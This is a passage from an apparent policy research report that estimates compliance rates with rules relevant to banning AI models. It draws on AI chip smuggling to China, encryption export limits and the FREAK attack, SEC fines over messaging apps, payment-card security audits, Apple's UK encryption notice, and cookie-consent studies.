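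*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the leakage is larger, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That would be 750,000 to a million chips if each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its server and cooling. The estimate dates from late 2026, so it could include a year of smuggling that Epoch AI's does not. Part of the evidence is that servers arriving in China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Only the firm's subscribers can see the full data behind the total.

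### A third of China's computing power, or 3% of the world's

Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, but only about 3% of the world's. The controls look like a failure by the first measure and a success by the second.

The global figure is closer to a noncompliance rate, because it compares the smuggled chips with all the chips that could have been smuggled. But it makes the controls look more effective than they were, since many of the world's AI chips belong to large American companies that had no reason to send them to China. A ban on a Chinese AI model would look similarly successful if the count included every firm that had never wanted to use the model. The noncompliance rate among buyers with both a motive and an opportunity to divert chips would be more useful for forecasting, but nobody has calculated it.

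The smuggled share of China's AI chips is more relevant to the purpose of the controls, which is to limit the country's computing power. But it measures compliance poorly because it also depends on how many chips China gets by other means. If Huawei doubled its production of AI chips, the share would fall even if smuggling stayed the same. Blocking legal imports raises the share even if no more chips are smuggled.

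The share also depends on whether the total includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. ChinaTalk's count does include them:

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 32% |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |

Excluding rented chips, the smuggled share would be 25%. The figure for rentals is very uncertain, but by this estimate Chinese companies obtained more than twice as much computing power by renting as by smuggling. Even full compliance with the controls would have left two routes open. Renting was generally legal until the rule of November 2026, as long as the chips' owner was not headquartered in China. Chinese companies could also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues.

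### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw and two other people connected with the company, Steven Chang and Willy Sun, alleging that they sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a Southeast Asian company that was passing them on to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, although it also alleges that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went there. The indictment does not name Supermicro, according to the think tank FDD (2026).

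Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Taiwan has indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal exports. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) relays a report that they include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees.

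The size of the orders should have raised questions. Grunewald reports that a Bangkok firm allegedly received the $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. In most of the smuggling cases Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for, and the seller supplied them anyway.

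It is unclear whether a count of law-breaking firms should include Supermicro. If the prosecutors are right, people close to the top of the company broke the law on a very large scale, but that would not show whether the company knew or whether its staff evaded sound internal rules.

### A few large intermediaries or many small ones

A few large cases dominate the known violations. Supermicro's case and that of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for about 89% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of twelve cases. US prosecutions show a similar pattern. Dennis counts four federal cases since November 2025, with eleven people charged and about $974 million in chips, servers or payments. The Supermicro case makes up just over half of that sum, while the smallest case involves a Florida company that received $3.89 million. The methods in these cases are broadly alike: front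 companies, false paperwork and shipment through a third country.

Publicly known cases probably overstate how concentrated the smuggling is, because a scheme worth billions leaves more traces than one worth thousands. Epoch AI cites a New York Times investigation that found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell banned chips, and a Wall Street Journal investigation that counted more than 70 distributors, many with only dozens of chips in stock. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) also describes a trade with many middlemen. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so sellers there can advertise quite openly. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace three likely routes into the country, including purchases by universities. This evidence suggests that there are a few large suppliers outside China and many small traders and buyers inside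 it.

Even the large entries on Epoch AI's list are uncertain, as the Megaspeed case shows. According to Grunewald, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but an audit by Nvidia could find only about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents, though its model allows that none of them may have gone to China. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies any smuggling. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If all the chips were accounted for, the list's total would fall from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

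Sources told The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. If true, this would raise the figure, but nobody has established how many of those chips are among the ones Megaspeed bought.

If violations are this concentrated, most exporters could be obeying the law while a few intermediaries supply most of the smuggled chips. The same could happen with a banned hosted model if a handful of resellers bought access and passed it on. Such concentration is less likely with an open-weight model, because users don't need an intermediary to get a copy. A firm also needs to copy the model only once, whereas a chip smuggler has to break the law again for every shipment.

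### Ordinary exporters

No one has measured what share of AI chip exporters comply with the controls. The smuggling estimates cannot be used to calculate it, because they start from suspected violators and do not count the firms that obeyed.

Enforcement counts are also a poor substitute, since they partly reflect how hard the government looks for violations. CNAS compared the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, with BIS's annual enforcement budget of about $55 million. An agency with so little money could miss many violations, and prosecutions might rise only because it had begun to look harder.

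Voluntary disclosures are another possible source of evidence. A firm that finds its own violation can report it to BIS in the hope of a lighter penalty. These reports could show a lot about honest mistakes, which smuggling cases rarely do. They would not give a compliance rate, because careful exporters are more likely than careless ones to find and report their errors. A company with ten disclosures may therefore be more law-abiding than one with none. The Epoch AI, CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates do not use disclosures.

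Sellers also inspect their customers, with mixed results. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment had been properly installed, yet Epoch AI lists the chips as smuggled. Dent (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials have found gaps in how Nvidia vets its customers. One explanation for weak checks, from CNAS, is that chip companies have much less experience with sensitive exports than arms manufacturers do. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in large orders, which may discourage strict checks.

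The response to the November 2026 rule may be the best sign of how ordinary firms behave. Within about two weeks, according to reports cited by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro had told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

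Some of these firms may have been waiting for licences. The banks' reaction looks more like over-compliance, or avoiding more than a rule forbids to be safe. These companies are large and easy for the US government to find and punish, so their caution is weak evidence of how an obscure reseller would behave. It does suggest that large, visible firms can react within days when a rule is clear and officials are plainly watching.

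### Whether the controls work despite the leakage

Defenders of the controls point out that China has obtained little computing power by any route. ChinaTalk puts China's total at about an eighth of the world's, including rented chips. Domestic production has not filled the gap. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even on very generous assumptions, Huawei would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI puts that year's figure below 4%. King (2026) concludes in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that the sales controls appear to be working overall, although cloud rentals could be adding more than 60% to China's computing power.

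Smuggling also makes the chips more expensive and less useful. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them, and ChinaTalk considers it unclear how well other engineers could repair one.

Sales of the H20 give a rough idea of how much computing power the controls kept from China. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which had the computing power of about 224,000 H100s. Had they been free to buy the same number of H100s instead, they would have gained about 1.3 million H100-equivalents more, almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. This overstates the effect, because H100s were scarce, buyers might have ordered fewer of them, and the H20 was better at running trained models than its arithmetic power suggests. Even so, the controls could plausibly have deprived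 China of more computing power than smuggling supplied.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the best-known critic of the controls, called them "a failure" in SpaceDaily's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). He argued that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50%. Nvidia profits from selling to China, so he is not a neutral critic. His criticism is also more about the policy's long-term effects than about whether firms obey it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) casts doubt on loosening the controls as a remedy, since allowing H200 sales did not appear to weaken China's drive to make its own chips.

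Nvidia has also dismissed smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", in the words of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is fair as a comparison with the world's computing power, of which the smuggled chips make up about 3%, but Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about as much as the US laboratory xAI had at the end of 2025. Smuggling on that scale is tolerable if the aim is to slow China's AI industry as a whole, but much more serious if the aim is to stop any Chinese company from training a frontier model. However, a company would have to gather the smuggled chips in one place to train such a model, and evidence from the resale market suggests that many are scattered among small buyers.

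## Encryption rules, from export limits to forbidden messaging apps

The United States restricted software exports long before it restricted exports of AI chips. In the 1990s it limited the strength of encryption American companies could sell abroad. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. An encryption program resembles an open-weight model more than a chip does, because the program and the model are equally easy to copy.

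### Weak encryption for foreign customers

Until 1996, the US regulated strong encryption under its arms export rules. The Commerce Department then took over, and in 2000 it loosened the limits on mass-market software, according to the lecture slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*.

The export limits applied to SSL, which protected connections between web browsers and websites. DigiCert's *FREAK* explains that exported SSL products could use RSA keys of at most 512 bits. RSA lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line, and anyone who can split its large public number into two primes can break it. Exported products usually encrypted the data itself with a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough to try one by one. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days with about 120 workstations. Americans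 could use 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same search would have taken 2^88 times as long.

The big software companies complained about the limits but complied. Netscape, which made the leading browser, sold a 128-bit edition in the United States and a 40-bit edition abroad. Lotus sold foreign customers a version of its Notes program with 64-bit keys, but gave the US National Security Agency (NSA) a way to recover 24 bits of each key, leaving it only 40 to guess. Nobody counted how many smaller exporters obeyed, so the industry's overall compliance rate is unknown.

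The limits did far less to stop individuals. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case without charges. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so PGP's supporters later published its source code as books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages to rebuild the program. Another free program, Fortify, unlocked full-strength encryption in the export editions of Netscape's browser.

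A foreign company could therefore get strong encryption even if every large American vendor obeyed the law. Likewise, if distributing an open-weight model were banned, companies could probably still get it, because one willing distributor is enough.

### How long the weak ciphers lasted

American websites had to work with foreign browsers, so servers supported the weak export ciphers alongside the strong ones. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) points out that engineers also wrote the export ciphers into TLS 1.0, the 1999 successor to SSL. The need for them largely disappeared in 2000, but many servers supported them for another fifteen years.

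In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited these leftovers. It works in four steps:

1. A browser asks a website for ordinary, strong RSA. An attacker who controls part of the network between them changes the request to export-grade RSA.
2. The server still supports the old cipher, so it replies with a 512-bit key.
3. A bug in the browser makes it accept the weak key, although it never asked for one.
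4. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or alter the traffic.

Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that researchers spent only about $100 to crack an export-grade key that the NSA used for its own website.

Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* described Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on encryption keys, and measured how many servers were vulnerable to it. Its scans are an unusually good record of how long a technical practice can persist.

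| Attack and date | Top million websites | Servers with certificates that browsers trust |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK, 3 March 2015 | 9.6% | 36.7% |
| FREAK, after patching began | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| Logjam, May 2015 | 8.4% | 3.4% |

None of these servers was breaking a rule. The scans measured how many organisations still supported encryption that a rule had once required, long after the requirement had ended. Most of them had presumably never checked. A banned AI model could remain inside an old product in the same way.

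The fall from 36.7% to 6.5% shows how fast such a problem can shrink once people know about it. A few hosting companies may have fixed thousands of servers at a time, which would explain why the share among popular websites hardly moved. But fixing one weakness did not remove the old software. In March 2016 researchers announced a third attack, DROWN, and 25% of popular sites were vulnerable to it, according to the slides on export-grade cryptography.

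### Bankers and their messaging apps

US financial firms, by contrast, must keep their business messages in a form that inspectors can read. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers and investment advisers to preserve certain electronic communications and hand them over on request. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC collects $390 million in latest crack down on off-channel communications* quotes the SEC as calling these records "the primary means of monitoring compliance" with securities law, including the rules against fraud.

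Messages that employees send from their own phones, by text or through an encrypted app such as WhatsApp or Signal, never reach the firm's archive. Regulators call this off-channel communication. The apps are legal, but firms typically forbade staff to use them for business, so an employee who did broke the employer's policy and also put the firm in breach of the law.

The SEC brought the first case of the current series in December 2021, against JPMorgan's securities business, then moved from the big Wall Street firms to smaller ones. Reports of the successive rounds allow a rough count.

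| SEC cases | Number | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to August 2023 | 30 | over $1.5 billion |
| September 2023 | 10 | $79 million |
| February 2024 | 16 | $81 million |
| August 2024 | 26 | over $390 million |
| September 2024 | 12 | $88.2 million |
| Total | 94 | about $2.1 billion |

The figures for the opening period come from the law firm Seward & Kissel (2023). Later figures come from FX News Group's *SEC imposes total of $79M in penalties on 10 firms*, FA Magazine's *SEC fines 16 advisors, brokers $81M over off-channel messaging*, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC enforcement sweep regarding off-channel communications net 26 more settlements* and InvestmentNews' *SEC hits nearly a dozen firms with $88M in penalties* (2024). The count may miss some single cases, and another group of firms settled in January 2025, so the true number is probably above 100. The Commodity Futures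 Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises derivatives, fined many of the same firms separately. Compliance Week puts the two agencies' combined penalties at nearly $3.6 billion.

Among the largest US banks, the base rate of at least one serious breach is six out of six. The SEC looked hardest at these firms, and by August 2023 it had penalised securities businesses belonging to all of them: JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Dividing the number of cases by the well over 15,000 brokers and advisers the SEC supervises would give a rate of less than 1%, but enforcement counts are as poor a guide here as they are for chip exports.

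That figure counts firms, not the employees or messages involved. Still, the SEC described "pervasive company-wide failures" at the 16 firms in the February 2024 round, dating back to at least 2019 or 2020, according to FA Magazine. At the 11 firms in the August 2023 round, the employees who routinely used unapproved channels included senior people, according to Seward & Kissel. A junior banker whose boss sends work messages on WhatsApp will reasonably conclude that the written policy doesn't apply in practice.

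### How far the parallel goes

This is probably the closest precedent for an employer's ban on a hosted AI model. The tool was useful, free and already on employees' phones. The rule was clear, and the firms were among the most heavily supervised in the world, with large departments to enforce it. Employees still broke it for years. A bank that forbids a chatbot today relies on the same departments and a similar written policy, and its staff can open the chatbot on their phones.

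AI use looks easier to hide than messaging. A message usually leaves a copy on the recipient's phone, so an investigator who asks for both phones can find it. A question typed into a chatbot on a personal device leaves a record only on that device and with the provider. But a ban on AI models also looks easier to obey in one respect, because nobody outside the firm expects an employee to use a particular model. Bankers often used a forbidden app because a client had written to them on it, and ignoring the client would have been awkward.

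The parallel with WhatsApp is much weaker for an open-weight model on a company server. Somebody has to install the model, pay for the hardware and keep it running, which is hard to do without the IT department knowing. A firm can gradually come to tolerate WhatsApp, but keeping a banned model would be closer to a deliberate decision.

Most of the violations date from before the crackdown or from its early stages, when firms had little reason to expect a large fine. The cases are therefore good evidence of how firms treat a clear rule that nobody seems to be enforcing, but weaker evidence of how the same firms behaved after seeing competitors fined. There is no comparable measurement for that later period.

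Even the large fines were small relative to the largest firms' profits. JPMorgan paid the two agencies $200 million in 2021, about a day and a half of that year's profit. The SEC was more lenient with firms that reported their own violations. In the August 2024 round, penalties ranged from $400,000 to $50 million, and the three firms that had done so paid between $1.6 million and $5.5 million. A month later, Qatalyst Partners, which had also reported its own violations and taken steps to fix them, paid no penalty.

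Some of the settlement terms probably worried firms as much as the money. Many had to hire an outside consultant to review their compliance. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, explained that a broker under such an order also lost its membership of FINRA, the industry body that polices brokers. The broker then had to apply to stay in business and accept heightened, costly supervision.

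### Enforcement since 2025

The firms that settled in January 2025 avoided that supervision. Sixteen firms with older settlements asked the SEC for similar terms, including a one-time audit instead of a two-year consultancy. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC denies bid to modify 16 firms' texting fine orders* (2025) reported that April that the SEC had refused. Apex Clearing, a broker, took the matter to the Fifth Circuit and lost in August 2026. According to Mealey's *5th Circuit Finds SEC's Denial Of Settlement Modification Not Arbitrary* (2026), the court reasoned that the harsher terms of the earlier settlements did not alone make the SEC's refusal arbitrary.

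The SEC has thus held firms to their old settlements while turning its attention elsewhere. SEC (2026) reports $343 million in civil penalties for all its cases in the year to September 2026, less than it imposed for messaging failures in its August 2024 round alone. Its stated priorities are fraud, market manipulation, insider trading and other serious violations. In *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* (Hodgkins), a lawyer at Covington attributes a drastic decline in enforcement to the agency's preference for pursuing fraud over technical violations. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, responds to such criticism by saying that penalties are not the "most telling" measure of the agency's work.

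The rule may also change. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* lists possible revisions to brokers' record-keeping duties among the SEC's plans. Brokers still have reason to be cautious, because FINRA has not followed the SEC's change of focus, according to Sullivan's *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (2026).

A fall in the number of messaging cases after January 2025 would therefore be weak evidence that bankers have stopped using the apps. The expected penalty has probably fallen, so firms have less reason to keep checking. The same could happen with an AI ban if a new administration had other priorities.

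### The duty to encrypt payment-card data

PCI DSS, a security standard that the card networks impose by contract, requires companies that handle card payments to encrypt card data when they send it over a public network and to make stored card numbers unreadable. Assessors check compliance every year, so this rule has a regular measurement that the other encryption rules lack.

For each year, Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives the share of firms that met every requirement and the control gap, which is the average share of requirements that firms failed to meet.

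| Year | Firms fully compliant | Control gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In 2023, almost 86% of firms were in breach of the standard, but the average firm had more than 95% of the required protections in place. The standard has about 250 requirements, and a firm that fails any one of them is not fully compliant.

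Failures were also concentrated in some firms. If every firm had an independent 4.5% chance of failing each of 252 requirements, the chance of passing them all would be 0.955^252, or about one in 110,000. But one firm in seven passed them all. Some firms must be very careful and others fairly careless, so the average failure rate is a poor forecast for any particular firm.

Compliance with the encryption duties themselves was high. In 2023, 90.5% of firms met the whole requirement on encrypting card data in transit, the highest share for any of the standard's twelve main requirements, and 93.8% made stored card numbers unreadable, as required. Modern software encrypts connections more or less automatically, which probably helps.

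Firms did worst at routine, ongoing work. Verizon found that 38.5% fell short on regular scans for security holes, and 27.7% did not keep a proper inventory of the computers and programs that handle card data. The inventory result is more worrying for an AI ban, because a firm can't delete a model it doesn't know it has.

Verizon's results look worse than official certificates would because its data come from interim assessments, several months before the final one. Nearly all the firms had passed an earlier assessment, so the table shows how many stayed compliant between inspections. Many of those that failed presumably fixed the problems before the final check. A government that asked firms to certify once a year that they had deleted a banned model would get a higher compliance rate than it would find by checking between certifications.

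The sample is small, too. The 2023 percentages are consistent with a sample of about 63 firms, nine of them fully compliant, and the 2022 percentages with about 34. If nine of 63 firms complied, the true rate could be between about 8% and 25%, given sampling error alone. Verizon considers its 2021 figures the least reliable because the pandemic reduced the number of assessments. It attributes part of the 2023 decline to the extra work of moving to a new version of the standard.

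These firms also do not represent everyone who takes cards. They are customers of six assessment companies, including Verizon, which also sells advice on how to comply. Verizon says it does not know what share of the world's assessments the sample covers. Many small shops assess themselves by questionnaire, so the sample leaves them out.

Compliance rates also vary by industry. eWeek reported from Verizon's 2018 edition that 77.8% of IT services firms were fully compliant, compared with 56.3% of retailers and 38.5% of hospitality firms. One would expect this order if technical skill matters more than goodwill, since a hotel chain has about as much reason as a software company to avoid leaking its customers' card numbers.

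### Apple and the British order

Governments sometimes order a company to weaken its encryption. Britain does this with a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. It gave one to Apple over Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of Apple's iCloud storage service that keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the data even if it receives a lawful request.

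Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) says Apple withdrew it entirely for British users, while Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026) describes a restriction on new users. The accounts probably differ because Apple stopped new sign-ups first and told existing users that they would have to turn the feature off later. People outside Britain could still switch it on as of 21 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

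Apple chose to stop offering the feature in one country rather than keep it there with a backdoor. Anthropic responded in a similar but broader way when it switched off two Claude models for all its customers. Apple's withdrawal also gave the British authorities much of what they apparently wanted, since Apple holds the keys to most of the iCloud data of people who don't use the feature.

Martin says that Apple appears to have "effectively complied", but the text of the notice is still secret. Withdrawing the feature may satisfy the notice if it covers only British users, but if it covers users elsewhere, Apple has obeyed only in part. Apple is also fighting the government in court, in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal case *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). The campaign group Privacy International filed a parallel complaint in March 2025, together with Liberty and two other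 claimants, and describes it in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the notice exists. It found the government had not shown that admitting this would damage national security. It has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The government maintains that the notice "simply requires" Apple to continue the help it has given police and intelligence agencies for years.

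It is impossible to calculate how often companies obey such notices. For almost two years the British government refused to say whether this one existed, and the public knew about it only from press reports. The press would report the withdrawal of a popular feature, but a company could quietly weaken its encryption after receiving a notice without the public finding out. Apple's response may therefore be unusual among recipients, or it may only be the one that became public.

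## How many firms follow data-protection law

Anyone with a web browser can check whether a site follows Europe's rules on tracking, whereas nobody can count how many companies obey secret orders like the one Apple received. Researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of sites and found that most of those that ask for consent do so improperly. But the British regulator got nearly all of the country's biggest sites to pass its tests within a few years, and it rarely had to do more than send a letter.

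The rules mostly concern cookies, small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often so that advertisers can recognise that person on other sites. Since 2009 the EU's ePrivacy Directive has required consent for any cookie that the service does not strictly need. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires that people give consent freely and can withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Most regulators take this to mean that refusing must be as easy as accepting, and that a site must wait for an answer before setting advertising cookies. Britain kept much the same rules when it left the EU.

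Websites make good evidence because they send the consent notice and cookies to every visitor's computer, so a researcher can test thousands of firms without asking their permission or relying on their honesty. However, cookie rules are only a small part of data-protection law, and tests of European sites leave out firms that comply by not offering a product in Europe, as AI companies have done with some models.

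### Two counts of consent notices

The largest test is by Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*. They took up to 10,000 popular sites from each of 31 countries, choosing sites under the country's own domain, such as .fr for France. In August and September 2024 their program loaded 254,148 of these sites and found a consent notice on 169,901. It recorded which buttons each notice offered and how prominent they were. A notice was "minimally compliant" if it met three conditions:

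- The first screen had an accept button and a reject button, about equally easy to see.
- No optional use of data was ticked in advance.
- Visitors could agree to some uses and refuse others, or open a settings page.

Only 15% of the notices passed. These appeared on about 10% of all the sites, but some of the sites without a notice presumably track nobody and don't need one. The most common fault was a missing reject button, on 56% of notices. Leaving it out benefits sites that sell advertising. In four experiments that Nouwens and colleagues review, removing the reject button from the first screen raised the share of visitors who accepted by 13 to 30 percentage points.

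In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) used two web archives to rebuild old copies of 11,364 sites in 30 countries, at 25 dates between 2018 and 2024. They found a cookie notice throughout the period on 2,479 of the sites. The share of these that let visitors either accept or reject all cookies rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024.

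The two results for 2024 are hard to reconcile. Nouwens and colleagues found a reject button on 45% of notices by looking only at the first screen, while Dimova and colleagues' figure was lower, at 30.66%, even though they counted a button on any screen. One reason may be that every site in the historical sample already had a notice in 2018, and some owners probably never updated it. The archives also miss parts of pages, and in a manual check the method found only 53% of the notices that were there. The rise since 2018 is therefore more reliable than the 30.66% figure.

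The choice of test can also change which country looks most law-abiding. Denmark has the highest share of notices with a reject button on the first screen (72%), but only 17% of Danish notices meet all three conditions. Spain has the highest share that meet all three, at 28%, and Slovenia has the lowest, at 3%.

### Why the studies disagree about regulators

Nouwens and colleagues found little sign that regulators had improved compliance. Whether a country had a history of fines had no detectable effect on its sites' compliance, and official guidance explained just 0.8% of the variation between sites. Dimova and colleagues, by contrast, found that across 23 countries, reject buttons were more common where the regulator had handled more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42) and where it had published guidance (0.62).

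Much of the disagreement comes from whether individual sites or national averages are compared. Sites in the same country vary enormously for reasons unrelated to the regulator, so any national influence looks small in a comparison of individual sites. Dimova and colleagues compared national averages, in which most of that variation cancels out. A factor that explains very little of the variation can still matter. In Nouwens and colleagues' model, a very popular site that built its own notice, in a country with neither guidance nor fines, had a 2.6% chance of complying. Guidance added 2.8 percentage points, more than doubling that chance.

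The measure of fines was also crude, because it treated a country that had imposed one small fine the same as one that had imposed many large ones. Nouwens and colleagues warn that no complete list of fines exists. Fines can also change what companies do in other countries. At the end of 2021 the French regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and Google then changed its notice throughout the EU. If other companies outside France responded to these fines, a comparison between countries with and without fines would miss part of the effect.

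The French case is probably the best evidence that fines matter, because the timing fits. Dimova and colleagues found a jump in French reject buttons by March 2022 and another by September, after Google announced its redesign. They saw no similar jump when the regulator published its recommendations in 2020, or when the grace period for following them ended in March 2021. French firms apparently responded more to the fines than to the guidance, even though guidance has the stronger correlation across countries. But the French sample contains only 81 sites, and one of the study's authors works for the French regulator.

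### The British campaign

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) set out to test the country's 1,000 most visited websites and pursue every one that failed. It checked whether each site stored advertising cookies before the visitor had accepted or rejected them, whether rejecting them was as easy as accepting them, and whether the site stored them even if the visitor did not consent.

ICO (2025) reports that 415 of the sites passed without intervention. Another 564 failed at first but passed after the regulator contacted them, and 21 were still failing in December 2025. The ICO first sent letters listing each site's faults, and opened investigations where the letters did not work. It issued only 17 preliminary enforcement notices, which warn a company that a formal order may follow.

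| Result | Sites |
|---|---|
| Passed unaided | 415 |
| Passed after the ICO contacted them | 564 |
| Still failing | 21 |

The noncompliance rate fell from 58.5% to 2.1%, even though many of the same firms had ignored the rule for years. Of the 585 sites that failed at first, 96% eventually passed, and the regulator had to send preliminary notices to only about 3%. Complying wasn't free, since a site with a proper reject button gets less consent and can presumably charge less for its advertising.

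The likely explanation is that the campaign made detection almost certain. Site owners who might reasonably have expected nobody to check now had a letter from the ICO, which had checked their sites and would do so again. Even a modest fine is a serious threat when detection is that likely. The ICO could do this with little effort because the evidence was on public web pages and the list had only 1,000 names.

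Some of the 564 sites would probably have improved anyway, because reject buttons were already spreading, and the ICO had no comparison group of sites that it left alone. It reports each site's most recent test result, so a site could have stopped complying since. The ICO worries that owners will "simply revert" once they think nobody is watching, and has promised to keep testing. The payment-card assessments give some reason for that worry, since most firms there had passed one annual check but were out of compliance before the next.

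A regulator could not easily copy this campaign for a banned open-weight model, because no outside tester can see it. The provider of a hosted model, though, could check all its accounts in much the same way.

### Reject buttons that do not work

Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, tested whether websites stop setting tracking cookies when a visitor rejects them. They built a program that clicks the reject button and records which cookies the site then sets, and ran it on 97,090 sites popular in the EU and Britain in March 2023. Of the 16,231 sites that offered a way to reject cookies, 65.4% still set cookies for analytics or advertising after the program had refused them.

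Popular sites were more likely to have a notice, but they also ignored refusals more often. Among sites that set such cookies, 24% of those in each country's top 1,000 had no notice, compared with 56% of much less popular ones. The top sites ignored 70% of refusals, compared with 57% for the less popular ones. Bouhoula and colleagues call the popular sites' notices a façade and blame a mixture of ignorance and malice, though their method cannot separate the two. A large site typically runs code from many advertising companies, and its owner may not know what all of it does.

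The British campaign tested for cookies that sites placed without consent, so its results measure more than whether sites displayed the right consent buttons. However, it covered only advertising cookies, and a browser test cannot show what a company does with personal data once the data are on its servers. A firm could pass every one of the ICO's checks and still sell customer records it had promised to delete.

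Later tests from Britain are less encouraging than the ICO's. Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, visited 2,061 sites from Britain in May 2026 and judged that half of the 1,058 cookie notices they found broke British rules. Of the 602 sites where their program managed to refuse cookies, 62% contacted more trackers after the refusal than before the program had clicked anything. The average number of requests rose only from 43.4 to 44.5 after refusing, compared with 218.5 after accepting. Refusing therefore prevented most of the extra tracking but did not stop the tracking that had started before the visitor chose. The sites came from a worldwide list, and British law does not apply to all of them, so the study is not a retest of the ICO's thousand sites.

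Solicitors Journal's *UK websites illegally dropping cookies without consent* reports an audit by ALT Agency, a web design firm, which found that 120 of 200 large British consumer sites set tracking cookies before the visitor had agreed. The ICO recorded 979 passes out of 1,000, but it did not count analytics cookies, whereas the agency counted both analytics and advertising cookies. According to Rijo (2026), in *Data (Use and Access) Act*, a 2025 British law exempts some analytics cookies from consent, so part of what the agency called illegal may now be allowed. The same law raised fines for breaking the cookie rules 35-fold.

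Firms can also obey the rule and still get round its purpose. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) examined 2,579 sites and found that 38.0% of the compliant notices used visual design to steer people towards accepting. European sites complied more often than others but were also more likely to use such designs. Another tactic is to make consent hard to withdraw. Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, found that sites that did this set 25% more cookies on average.

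### What privacy staff say about their own industry

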